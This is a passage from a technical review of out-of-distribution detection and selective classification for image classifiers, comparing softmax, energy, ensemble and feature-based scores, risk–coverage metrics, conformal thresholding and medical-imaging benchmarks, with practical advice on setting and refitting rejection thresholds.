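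Disagreement seems to be more useful in this mixture than in an ensemble of similar networks. Averaging the three classifiers' separate MSPs, which ignores whether they chose the same class, consistently gave the worst detection of the scores that *COOkeD* compares. In Xia and Bouganis's ensemble of five ResNet-50s, ignoring disagreement barely worsened detection. Classifiers that learned from different data and in different ways are less likely to make the same mistake about an unfamiliar image, so their disagreement is probably a better warning.

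## Rejecting misclassified and unfamiliar images with one score

Most of the comparisons so far reward a system for accepting a familiar image, even if the classifier then assigns it the wrong class. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, object that this isn't what builders want. Papers on out-of-distribution detection usually give preventing wrong answers as their purpose, but test whether a score separates images from different data sets. A wrong diagnosis harms a patient whether the disease was missing from the training classes or the classifier confused two diseases it was trained on. A classifier in use therefore needs a score that ranks its right answers above both kinds of wrong answer.

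A score can be good at one of these jobs and poor at the other. Suppose a network tells cats from dogs using two features, $z_1$ and $z_2$. Its logits are $-z_1$ for "cat" and $z_1$ for "dog", so $z_2$ has no effect on the prediction. The class averages are at (−2, 0) for cats and (2, 0) for dogs. The network answers "dog" for all four of these images:

| Image | Features | Answer | MSP | Distance to nearest class average |
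|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear dog | (2.5, 0.5) | Right | 0.993 | 0.71 |
| Unusual dog | (1.5, 2) | Right | 0.953 | 2.06 |
| Ambiguous cat | (0.1, 0) | Wrong | 0.550 | 1.90 |
| Horse | (2, 6) | Wrong | 0.982 | 6.00 |

With MSP, the system rejects the cat first, the unusual dog second and the horse third. The distance reverses this order, so neither score can reject both wrong answers without also rejecting the dog.

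Real networks behave similarly. In *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) trained ResNet-50 networks on 200 ImageNet classes. MSP separated right answers from mistakes with an AUROC of 90.4%, compared with 82.1% for energy. When the unfamiliar images were plants from iNaturalist, the two scores separated them from right answers almost equally well (94.2% for MSP and 94.1% for energy). Energy still does better on the usual test with those images, because the test counts both right answers and mistakes as familiar, and energy scores the two more alike than MSP does.

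### Risk–coverage curves

Selective classification is the task of answering some images and declining the rest. Its two basic quantities, which *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines for general losses, are simple when every wrong answer costs the same. Coverage is the share of images the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong:

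$$\text{coverage} = P\bigl(S(x)<\lambda\bigr), \qquad \text{selective risk} = P\bigl(\text{wrong} \mid S(x)<\lambda\bigr).$$

Any answer to an unfamiliar image counts as wrong. Lowering the threshold $\lambda$ reduces coverage and, if the score is useful, also reduces the risk. The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) averages the selective risk over all coverages. For $n$ test images, *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes it as the plain average of the risks at coverages $1/n, 2/n, \dots, 1$.

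Here is the curve for the four images above, answered in order of their MSP:

| Newly answered | Coverage | Wrong so far | Selective risk | Wrong so far, out of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear dog | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Horse | 50% | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Unusual dog | 75% | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Ambiguous cat | 100% | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The AURC is (0 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/2)/4 = 0.333. The distance score swaps the horse and the cat in the ranking, which gives the same AURC. A perfect ranking would put both dogs first and have an AURC of 0.208. Its AURC can't be zero because the selective risk at full coverage is the error rate.

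AURC therefore depends on the classifier's accuracy as well as on the ranking, and researchers disagree about whether it should. Jaeger and colleagues want one number that reflects both. A method that changes the network also changes which images the network gets wrong, so the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers tests each method on a different set of mistakes. A method could even improve its AUROC by adding mistakes that are easy to spot. ConfidNet, a small extra network that predicts the probability of the true class, beat Monte Carlo dropout on this AUROC for both CIFAR datasets, but the dropout networks made fewer mistakes and had a lower AURC.

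Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, prefer AUROC because the risk–coverage curve also depends on the classifier's accuracy. An ensemble usually makes fewer mistakes than one network, so its curve can be lower even if it is no better at recognizing its own mistakes. Someone choosing a whole system needs the risk–coverage curve, while someone choosing a score for a fixed network can use either measure.

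### AUGRC and the weight of confident mistakes

A more technical fault of AURC is that it gives too much weight to high-confidence mistakes. A mistake on the image ranked most confident raises the selective risk at every level of coverage, especially at low coverage, where the system has answered few images. In a test with 10,000 images, that mistake adds about 14 times as much to the AURC as one in the middle of the ranking.

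Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, show that AURC can improve even when accuracy and the ranking of right answers above wrong ones both get worse. Suppose two classifiers each answer ten images. The first is wrong on its most and least confident answers, and the second on its fourth, fifth and sixth most confident. The first has better accuracy (80% against 70%) and a better ranking (an AUROC of 50% against 43%), but its AURC is worse (0.303 against 0.259, where lower is better).

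They instead divide the number of wrong answers by the number of all images, not just the answered ones, as in the last column of the table above. The average of this "generalized risk" is the area under the generalized risk–coverage curve (AUGRC). The AUGRC is 0.25 for the four images. For the two classifiers it is 0.11 and 0.18, which ranks the better one first. A mistake at the top of the ranking now counts only twice as much as one in the middle.

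For a large test set, AUGRC follows from the accuracy $a$ and the AUROC for right against wrong answers:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2.$$

The first term comes from imperfect ranking, and the second remains even when the ranking is perfect. Improving either accuracy or AUROC always lowers the total.

When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 scores by AUGRC instead of AURC, the top three changed on five of six data sets. On CIFAR-10, dropout entropy had a better AURC than a second score with better accuracy and a better ranking. Four very confident mistakes, out of 446, were most of the reason the second score did worse. The most confident mistakes of both scores were on ambiguous or wrongly labeled images, so AURC can magnify the effect of errors in the test labels.

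### Softmax confidence in FD-Shifts

Jaeger and colleagues built the FD-Shifts benchmark to compare scores from separate research fields on the same failures. They trained networks on six data sets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers, tissue slides, wildlife camera photographs and ImageNet classes merged into broad groups. They tested the networks on familiar images, corrupted images, unseen subclasses (such as a new breed of a known animal) and new classes. The scores included MSP, entropy, the highest logit, several dropout scores with 50 passes, and three methods that learn to estimate confidence during training. They also measured Mahalanobis distances in the features of a pretrained vision transformer.

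The table gives some of the AURCs for convolutional networks, multiplied by 1,000. Lower is better.

| Test | MSP | MSP with dropout | Highest logit | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras, familiar | 62.3 | 52.6 | 90.2 | 143 |
| ImageNet groups, unseen subclasses | 175 | 173 | 188 | 176 |
| CIFAR-100, familiar | 70.2 | 67.0 | 87.6 | 72.7 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 289 | 269 | 312 | 290 |
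| CIFAR-100 against Tiny ImageNet | 321 | 318 | 270 | 285 |
| House numbers against CIFAR-100 | 55.8 | 54.9 | 53.0 | 56.0 |

Softmax confidence, with or without dropout, performed best overall. The highest logit did better only on new classes, mostly those that clearly differ from the training data. The Mahalanobis distance had the same weakness. On CIFAR-100, it improved the transformer's AURC against Tiny ImageNet from 255 to 222 but worsened it from 70 to 158 on unseen subclasses. The classifier can often correctly label a new kind of fish as a fish, but a distance score may reject that answer because the fish looks unfamiliar.

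Jaeger and colleagues left misclassified familiar images out of the new-class tests, so "best overall" refers to separate tests rather than one mixed stream of images. They also didn't test deep ensembles. Dropout could also make results worse. On the tissue slides, the transformer's AURC under shift was 62.5 without dropout and 304 with it.

Computing the softmax with 64-bit instead of 32-bit numbers can improve maximum softmax probability (MSP) with little extra computation. With 32-bit numbers, two images whose top logits lead by 18 and 25 both get a probability of exactly 1, so MSP can't rank them. For the transformer on CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit numbers raised the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers from 85.9% to 94.9%. Dividing the logits by a temperature first also reduces the rounding. Published MSP results for very confident networks may therefore be too low.

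### Different scores for mistakes and new classes

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, extended this work to more of the recent post-hoc scores. They trained a small convolutional network, VGG-13, from scratch and fine-tuned a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100's superclasses and Tiny ImageNet. They sorted the sets of unfamiliar images into near, middle and far by their distance from the training images in CLIP's feature space. For each test, they reported the group of scores that were statistically tied for best.

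Scores computed from the probabilities, such as MSP and a generalized form of entropy, led on mistakes for both networks. For new classes, the best choice depended on the network:

- On the convolutional network, energy and the highest logit did well on near images. On middle and far images, the leaders were geometric scores, which measure how close an image's features are to a class average, to training images or to the boundary between classes.
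- On the transformer, the most consistent scores were GradNorm, which combines the size of the features with the softmax output, and a score that measures how badly the main patterns in the training features reproduce those of the new image.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute the difference to how the features are arranged. In the convolutional network trained on Tiny ImageNet, each class's features formed a tight cluster around their average, so an image's distance from the clusters was informative. The fine-tuned transformer kept more of the structure it had learned in pretraining, and its clusters were looser.

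A score that is best at detecting new classes can't simply replace MSP, because it may be poor at detecting misclassified images. In Xia and Bouganis's ResNet-50 tests, GradNorm separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 60%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also found that dropout helps more as the number of classes grows. The table compares the best AUGRC (multiplied by 1,000) they reached without and with dropout at test time.

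| Familiar data | Classes | Familiar images, without / with dropout | Unfamiliar sets on which dropout was better |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 3.9 / 4.5 | 1 of 8 |
| CIFAR-100 superclasses | 20 | 145.7 / 144.6 | 4 of 8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 54.4 / 52.6 | 4 of 8 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 97.1 / 91.4 | 8 of 8 |

The trend is plausible but is based on four data sets that differ in more than their number of classes. Each entry is also the best of many combinations of score and training method. FD-Shifts compares the same score with and without dropout. In that comparison, dropout helped MSP even with ten classes, lowering its AURC on familiar CIFAR-10 images from 5.62 to 5.23.

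### Why ensembles do well on the combined task

Kim, Koo and Hwang (2021) tested deep ensembles on misclassified and unfamiliar images together in *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks*. For their larger benchmark, they trained ResNet-152 networks on 200 ImageNet classes. The unfamiliar images came from 200 related ImageNet classes and from separate collections of food, objects and scenes. AURCs are multiplied by 1,000.

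| Method | Accuracy (%) | AURC, mistakes only | AURC, mistakes and unfamiliar images | Near-OOD AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, MSP | 81.1 | 42.1 | 585.7 | 77.5 |
| Ensemble of five, MSP | 84.3 | 29.6 | 570.0 | 79.1 |
| Dropout, MSP | 81.1 | 39.1 | 585.0 | 77.7 |
| Outlier exposure | 83.2 | 34.4 | 576.0 | 79.2 |
| ODIN | 81.1 | 45.3 | 590.1 | 77.4 |
| ReAct | 81.1 | 67.3 | 618.2 | 75.3 |
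| Energy, fine-tuned with outliers | 80.8 | 74.1 | 625.0 | 77.9 |

The ensemble had the lowest AURC on the combined task, as it did on a smaller benchmark made from CIFAR-100. ODIN, ReAct and energy, all designed for unfamiliar images, did worse than plain MSP on the combined task. The combined AURCs are high because most of the test images are unfamiliar. With the test set sizes that Kim and colleagues list, even a perfect ranking would give the single network an AURC of about 510.

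Higher accuracy explains a good part of the ensemble's advantage. On mistakes alone, the single network has an AURC of 42.1 and the ensemble 29.6. Perfect rankings would give them AURCs of about 19 and 13, so the difference in accuracy alone would account for roughly half of the drop.

In the smaller benchmark, Kim and colleagues found that the ensemble's predictions for near-OOD classes were much like a single network's, with high probability for related known classes. They conclude that the ensemble separates these images from familiar ones better mainly because it is more confident on familiar images, rather than less confident on near-OOD images.

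That can be true only in a limited sense, since an ensemble is never more confident than its members are on average. Averaging can still widen the confidence gap between familiar images and others by lowering confidence less on the familiar ones. But an ensemble may remain quite confident about an unfamiliar image that resembles a known class. Kim and colleagues found that even the ensemble was slightly more confident about near-OOD images than about misclassified familiar ones.

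### SIRC: adding a sign of unfamiliarity to softmax confidence

Softmax confidence is good at detecting misclassified images, and feature-based scores are good at detecting some unfamiliar ones, so it is natural to combine them. A weighted sum does this badly because the feature score also changes the ranking of familiar images, even though that score can't distinguish correct from incorrect classifications among them. Xia and Bouganis designed softmax information retaining combination (SIRC) to use the feature score mainly when it is abnormal.

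Let $S_1$ be a softmax confidence such as MSP, with a highest possible value of $S_1^{\max}$, and let $S_2$ be a feature score that tends to be lower for unfamiliar images. With the sign turned so that high values lead to rejection, SIRC is

$$S(x) = \bigl(S_1^{\max} - S_1(x)\bigr)\Bigl(1 + e^{-b\,(S_2(x)-a)}\Bigr).$$

The first factor is the softmax uncertainty, and the second is a multiplier. Xia and Bouganis set $a$ three standard deviations below the average of $S_2$ on familiar images and $b$ to one divided by the standard deviation, so the method needs no unfamiliar images. For images with an average $S_2$, the multiplier is 1.05, so their ranking stays close to that of softmax. For images with an $S_2$ six standard deviations below the average, the multiplier is 21.

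If $S_1$ is MSP and $S_2$ is minus the distance in the cat-and-dog example, and the distances of familiar images average 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the scores are 13.2 for the horse, 0.54 for the cat, 0.06 for the unusual dog and 0.007 for the clear dog. Rejecting images that score above 0.1 removes both wrong answers and keeps both right ones.

Xia and Bouganis tested the method on their ResNet-50 networks and nine sets of unfamiliar images. One of their feature scores was the residual, which is the size of the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of the training features. ViM, a rival method, adds the residual to the energy score. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers that the system accepts when it accepts 95% of the right ones.

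| Score | Mistakes | Unfamiliar images, mean | Related ImageNet classes | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 52.1 | 43.3 | 59.7 | 36.6 |
| Entropy | 54.1 | 38.2 | 58.5 | 30.8 |
| Energy | 69.8 | 35.3 | 68.7 | 22.5 |
| ViM | 78.1 | 38.1 | 80.3 | 7.6 |
| SIRC, MSP and residual | 52.1 | 35.0 | 60.0 | 19.8 |
| SIRC, entropy and residual | 54.0 | 30.1 | 58.9 | 15.7 |

SIRC accepted fewer unfamiliar images than the softmax score it started from, and was almost as good at rejecting misclassified ones. But it did not improve on softmax for the related ImageNet classes. The residual alone was worse than guessing on those classes (an AUROC of 44%), and SIRC's advantage is that such a weak signal does little harm.

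The best score depends on the proportion of unfamiliar images. These networks misclassified 19% of familiar images. If 1,000 of 10,000 images were unfamiliar, the mean figures imply that the system would accept about 1,320 wrong answers with MSP, 1,550 with energy and 1,220 with SIRC using entropy. Energy would accept fewer wrong answers than MSP only if at least about 30% of the images were unfamiliar. The best score also depends on how serious each kind of error is, and Xia and Bouganis found that plain MSP was best when mistakes on familiar images were the main concern. They tested SIRC on single convolutional networks, so its value for ensembles and transformers is still unknown.

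### Medical images

Bernhardt and colleagues tested nine scores on six kinds of medical image, including chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and retina photographs. They used only familiar images, reasoning that these will make up most of a deployed system's input. None of the more elaborate scores consistently beat softmax confidence at separating right from wrong answers. Ensembles of three networks were more accurate than single networks, for example 92.1% against 90.2% on abdominal scans, but their scores weren't consistently better at identifying the remaining mistakes. This is compatible with the good AURCs that Kim and colleagues found for ensembles, because AURC also improves when a model makes fewer mistakes.

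Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, added corruptions, data from other clinics and unseen forms of disease, again without testing ensembles. MSP averaged over dropout passes performed best overall, but only slightly better than plain MSP. On chest X-rays from other sources, for example, the AURC was 22.1% with dropout and 23.1% without. Some rankings reversed between two versions of the same shift. One learned confidence score was the best on skin images from one hospital but fell behind on those from another.

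No score worked well on the hardest skin test. MSP had an AURC of 0.5% on lesion types like those in the training data, but 49.3% on types the training data lacked. The best score only lowered this to 45.5%. The new lesions were still either benign or malignant, so each had a correct label, but many of the benign ones had the rough surfaces and irregular shapes of the malignant lesions the network was trained on.

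## Setting the threshold and checking it in use

AUROC and the risk–coverage measures average over many thresholds, but a system in use needs one. A builder can set it with familiar images alone:

1. Finish every other choice first: the networks, the temperature and the score.
2. Compute the scores of familiar images that played no part in training or in those choices.
3. Decide what share of familiar images the system should accept, for instance 95%.
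4. Set the threshold so that 95% of the held-out scores fall below it.
5. Test the system on several sets of unfamiliar images that influenced none of the choices, and look at each set separately.

Training images are unsuitable for step 2 because a network responds differently to them than to new images of the same classes. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that detectors calibrated on training images rejected 1.94 times as many familiar images as intended. At that ratio, a target rejection rate of 5% would become almost 10%.

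### What the false-alarm guarantee covers

Conformal prediction, a family of methods for turning scores into statistical guarantees, makes step 4 exact. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, apply it to rejection scores. With $n$ held-out familiar images $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the p-value of a new image $x$ is

$$u(x) = \frac{1 + \text{number of } x_i \text{ with } S(x_i) \ge S(x)}{n+1}.$$

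A low p-value means few familiar images look as unfamiliar as this one. The system rejects the image if $u(x) \le \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate the builder will tolerate. With 1,000 held-out images and $\alpha = 5\%$, it rejects images that score above the 50th highest held-out score. If the new image is familiar and comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to have any of the 1,001 possible ranks. Fifty of those ranks lead to rejection, so the chance of a false alarm is just under 5%.

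That chance is an average over all the held-out sets the builder might have drawn, and *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) calls such guarantees weak for this reason. For one particular set, the false-alarm rate follows a beta distribution with parameters $\ell$ and $n+1-\ell$, where $\ell$ is $(n+1)\alpha$ rounded down. At a target of 5%, the rate will fall in these ranges 95% of the time:

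| Held-out familiar images | Actual false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6% to 9.9% |
| 1,000 | 3.7% to 6.4% |
| 10,000 | 4.6% to 5.4% |

Novello and colleagues checked the formula on 530,000 extra house-number images, split into 53 held-out sets. At a target rate of 10%, the actual rates across the sets closely matched the predicted distribution.

A builder who needs more certainty can aim for a lower false-alarm rate. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) gives a search for the cutoff that keeps this rate under a limit with a chosen probability. To be 90% sure of staying under 5% with 1,000 held-out images, the system would reject only images that score above the 41st highest held-out score instead of the 50th, which gives an average false-alarm rate of 4.1%.

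The guarantee doesn't cover how many unfamiliar images the system catches. A random score would meet the same guarantee and catch 5% of them. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) points out that flagging outliers well depends on the score. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) adds that balancing false alarms against misses requires unfamiliar examples, which is why step 5 matters even though it doesn't set the threshold.

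### How many rejections are useful

Suppose 10,000 images arrive, 100 of them unfamiliar, and the system accepts 95% of familiar images. It wrongly rejects 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones. The number of unfamiliar images it catches depends on the score. In the tests on 200 ImageNet classes, five networks with averaged energy had a mean FPR@95 of 43.38%, and a single network with MSP had 66.55%. At those rates, the ensemble would catch about 57 of the 100 unfamiliar images and the single network about 33.

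This calculation is right only if those figures count familiar images as positive. Otherwise, 43.38% would be the share of familiar images rejected, or almost 4,300 of them. Xia and Bouganis don't state the convention where they report the figures, but familiar images are almost certainly the positive group. In their companion paper, with the same classes and type of network, they plot the false positive rate of unfamiliar images against the true positive rate of familiar ones. In later work, they also equate the share of familiar images accepted with the true positive rate.

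Even with the ensemble, only 57 of the 552 rejections are unfamiliar images. That share depends heavily on how common such images are:

| Unfamiliar images in 10,000 | Familiar images rejected | Unfamiliar images caught, ensemble / single | Unfamiliar share of rejections, ensemble / single |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 6 / 3 | 1.1% / 0.7% |
| 100 | 495 | 57 / 33 | 10.3% / 6.3% |
| 1,000 | 450 | 566 / 335 | 55.7% / 42.6% |
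| 5,000 | 250 | 2,831 / 1,673 | 91.9% / 87.0% |

The catch rates are averages over nine unfamiliar sets, and the rate is much lower on the hardest set, which contains ImageNet classes that resemble the known ones. On that set, the ensemble's FPR@95 was 80.47% and the single network's was 82.21%. The ensemble would catch about 20 of 100 such images and the single network about 18, a gain of two images from four extra networks and a better score.

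Some rejections of familiar images are also useful, because the classifier would have got those images wrong. A builder with labeled held-out images can set the threshold to accept 95% of the images the classifier gets right, instead of 95% of all familiar images. At that setting, the single network with MSP that Xia and Bouganis compared with SIRC rejects 48% of the images it gets wrong and 57% of unfamiliar images. With an error rate of 19%, it would reject about 1,360 of the 10,000 images: 401 it got right, 901 it got wrong and 57 unfamiliar ones. About 70% of these rejections would prevent a wrong answer, but people would have to review more than twice as many images as with the first threshold.

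With a fixed threshold, the share of rejections that are false alarms changes with the mix of images. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, show that a builder can control the average share by judging images in batches. The usual procedure, due to Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the p-values of $m$ images and rejects the $k$ smallest, for the largest $k$ at which the $k$-th p-value is at most $kq/m$, where $q$ is the tolerated share of false alarms. To reject 50 of 10,000 images at $q = 20\%$, all 50 need p-values of 0.001 or less, which requires at least 999 held-out images. The procedure therefore misses unfamiliar images that look only moderately unusual.

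### Using the threshold to save computation

Once the threshold is fixed, an ensemble doesn't have to run in full on every image. If the first network scores an image far from the threshold, the other networks probably won't change the decision. Xia and Bouganis therefore run one network first and send the rest of the ensemble only the images whose scores fall in a window around that network's threshold. If the system is to accept 80% of familiar images and the window covers 15 percentiles on each side, 30% of images go to the second network. A two-network ensemble then averages about 1.3 passes per image instead of two.

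In an ImageNet test with two EfficientNets, scoring some images with one network and the rest with both came close to the full ensemble's performance near the chosen threshold. The builder has to set the final threshold again using the combined system's scores, because some come from one network and others from two.

### Familiar images in a new style

The false-alarm guarantee assumes that new familiar images come from the same source as the held-out ones. A new camera or a dirty lens breaks this assumption. OpenOOD v1.5's full-spectrum test gives a rough indication of how such changes affect false alarms, since it counts altered pictures of the known classes as familiar.

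On ImageNet-1K, the AUROC of MSP fell from 85.23% to 72.32% on far-OOD images and by 15 points on near-OOD images. Zhang and colleagues found that most other methods also lost more than ten points on near-OOD images. MOS, a training method that sorts the classes into groups, lost the least on these images, falling from 72.85% to 66.17%, and ended with a higher AUROC than MSP despite starting with a lower one.

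The drop somewhat overstates the harm. Accuracy also fell, from 76.18% to 54.35%, so the classifier would have mislabeled many of the altered pictures, and rejecting those is right. The harm comes from rejecting altered pictures that the classifier could still have labeled correctly. In use, this failure shows up as a sudden rise in rejections from one source, and reviewers find that the rejected pictures mostly belong to known classes.

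### Known objects in "unfamiliar" test sets

A bad result in step 5 may be due to the test images. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) checked 400 random pictures from each of the popular unfamiliar sets for ImageNet for objects from its thousand classes. After leaving out unclear cases, they found such objects in 59.5% of the Places images, 57.0% of Species, 41.6% of SSB-hard, 25.6% of Textures, 4.9% of OpenImage-O and 2.5% of the iNaturalist plants. Sometimes the whole category overlaps, as with "hayfield" and ImageNet's "hay". In other pictures the object is incidental, such as a pole beside a desert road.

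Test images that are meant to be unfamiliar but contain known objects penalize the better classifier. In one such image, a vision transformer recognized a pole with 53% confidence, above its threshold of 38%, and the evaluation counted this as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 guessed "horse cart" with 9% confidence and rejected the image, which the evaluation counted as a success. On the Species dataset, more than 85% of one strong detector's apparent errors were on pictures that contained known objects.

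SSB-hard is half of OpenOOD v1.5's near-OOD test for ImageNet. If 41.6% of its images look familiar, even a perfect detector would reach an AUROC of only about 79% on it, because it would score 100% on the unfamiliar images and 50% on the rest. The near-OOD figures for ImageNet therefore probably understate how well detectors work, and small differences between methods in these figures mean little.

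Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO, the other half of that test, and checked each image by hand. They count an image as unfamiliar only if it contains no known object, even in the background. That is strict for a system that should label the main subject, so a builder should decide which definition applies before checking a test set. They also supply artificial images that imitate problems such as a camera failure. Surprisingly many detectors, including some that did well on photographs, had trouble with these, so the test should also include blank and garbled frames.

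### Wrong training labels

*A noisy elephant in the room* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2024) tested 20 post-hoc detectors on 396 classifiers, most of them trained on partly wrong labels. For CIFAR-10, it used labels from a project in which three people labeled every image. The majority vote was wrong for 9% of images, one person's label picked at random was wrong for 17%, and the worst of the three labels was wrong for 40%. The table gives the median AUROC, in percent, over seven sets of unfamiliar images.

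| Score | Clean labels | 9% wrong | 17% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 94.5 | 89.5 | 88.8 | 88.6 |
| Nearest neighbor | 93.6 | 90.1 | 87.7 | 86.3 |
| Temperature scaling | 91.7 | 85.8 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Energy | 91.3 | 84.9 | 89.9 | 83.0 |

Much of the damage appears at the lowest noise level, which is plausible for a data set labeled by volunteers. The detectors were also poor at telling misclassified familiar images from unfamiliar ones. That matters less if the system should reject both, but more misclassified images mean more work for reviewers.

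Step 4 doesn't reveal this problem because it uses scores but no labels. The threshold will accept 95% of familiar images no matter how bad the training labels were. The signs of bad labels are low accuracy on held-out images with carefully checked labels, and reviewers who disagree with the training labels of similar images.

### Medical images: referral and monitoring

How a medical imaging system should handle a changed image depends on what the system is for. In *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025) studied a classifier that identifies which part of a fetus an ultrasound image shows. They also trained networks on the same images to predict other properties, such as the scanner used, and computed uncertainty scores from each network. They trained 160 classifiers in total, across four tasks, eight methods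 and five random seeds.

The scanner network was best at detecting images from other hospitals with different equipment, presumably because it had learned to respond to texture and noise. The anatomy network was by far the best at detecting views of other body parts from the original source. It was also generally better for deciding when the anatomy classifier should decline to answer, even on images from the other hospitals, since an image from an unfamiliar scanner can still be easy to classify.

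Wong and colleagues therefore recommend choosing by detection performance for a system that watches for changes in the data, and by accuracy on the remaining images for one that refers uncertain cases to clinicians. The thresholds can differ as well. A referral threshold determines whether each patient's image goes to a clinician, so it depends on how harmful a mistake would be and how much time clinicians have. A monitoring system can look at a week's images together. If its score normally flags 5% of images but flags 15% of those from a new scanner, it misses most of the new scanner's images individually, but the increase is clear over a thousand images.

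In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) tested 24 post-hoc methods on tissue slides, surgical video and brain scans. The ranking was very different from the one on ImageNet. All values are near-OOD AUROCs in percent, and the ImageNet-1K figures come from Zhang and colleagues.

| Score | Mean of three medical tests | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, several layers | 96.1 | 49.7 |
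| ViM | 80.7 | 72.1 |
| Nearest neighbor | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| ASH | 57.6 | 78.2 |
| MSP | 53.2 | 76.0 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 53.0 | – |
| Energy | 48.8 | 75.9 |

On surgical video, the classifier's "grasper" predictions had an average confidence of 79% on familiar frames and 94% on frames from robotic surgery with other instruments. No threshold can fix a score that ranks unfamiliar images above familiar ones. The study didn't include deep ensembles, and averaging might not help if every member made the same mistake with high confidence.

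The distance over several layers gets much of its lead from differences between scanners and laboratories. It did far worse on slides from the same scanner and institution that differed only in the type of tumor. Gutbrod and colleagues also tuned the methods on images from the same near-OOD sources as the test, which a hospital couldn't do for a disease it hasn't seen.

Gutbrod and colleagues also question the usual view, shared by Zhang and colleagues, that a detector should accept altered images of known classes. They argue that medical training data are often too scarce for a classifier to cope with such changes, so detecting them can be more useful. A builder can decide case by case, by measuring accuracy on the altered images. In the fetal ultrasound study, accuracy fell at a second hospital and fell further on images from less advanced scanners, which is a reason to flag at least the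 images from those scanners.

### What to log and when to refit

For every image, the system should store the score, the threshold, the predicted class, the network version, the time and the source (such as the camera or clinic). Reviewers should record whether each rejected image was unfamiliar, a familiar image the classifier got wrong, or a familiar image it got right. Without these records, it would be hard to tell whether a rise in rejections came from a dirty lens or a new kind of object.

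People also need to check a random sample of accepted images, since misses don't appear among the rejections. In the example with 100 unfamiliar images, the ensemble accepts about 9,450 images, 43 of them unfamiliar. A sample of 500 would contain two or three of these, so estimating the miss rate takes a larger sample or more time.

The rejection rate for each source is the quickest warning. With a true rate of 5%, a batch of 1,000 familiar images will usually have a rate between 3.5% and 6.5%, so 8% deserves a look. The verdicts then point to the remedy:

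- If most of the extra rejections are familiar images that the classifier gets right, the builder should reset the threshold with held-out images that include the new source.
- If accuracy on familiar images has fallen, the network needs retraining on such images, and a new threshold would only hide the problem.
- If the same unknown object keeps turning up, it may be time to add a class.

The threshold also needs refitting after any change to the networks, temperature, scoring method or image preprocessing, because each can change the scores.

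Refitting the threshold on recent images is risky because some of them may be unfamiliar. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 recent images are unfamiliar, and the ensemble rejects 566 of them along with 450 familiar ones. Resetting the threshold to reject only 5% of the stream would cut rejections from 1,016 to 500, and many unfamiliar images would get through. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* analyzes detectors that also add images from the stream to their stored examples. In some of its models, wrong additions reinforce one another until the detector's behavior changes abruptly at a critical level of contamination, and lowering the contamination doesn't immediately undo the change.

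The same paper offers a correction for builders who have only the mixed stream. It estimates an upper limit on the share of unfamiliar images and lowers the rejection rate accordingly. With a limit of 10% and a target of 5%, the system rejects at most the top 4.5% of the stream. Even if all of those images were familiar, they would be only 5% of the familiar images. This limits false alarms but misses more unfamiliar images when they are common. A few thousand recent images that people have confirmed as familiar are therefore a better basis for the new threshold.
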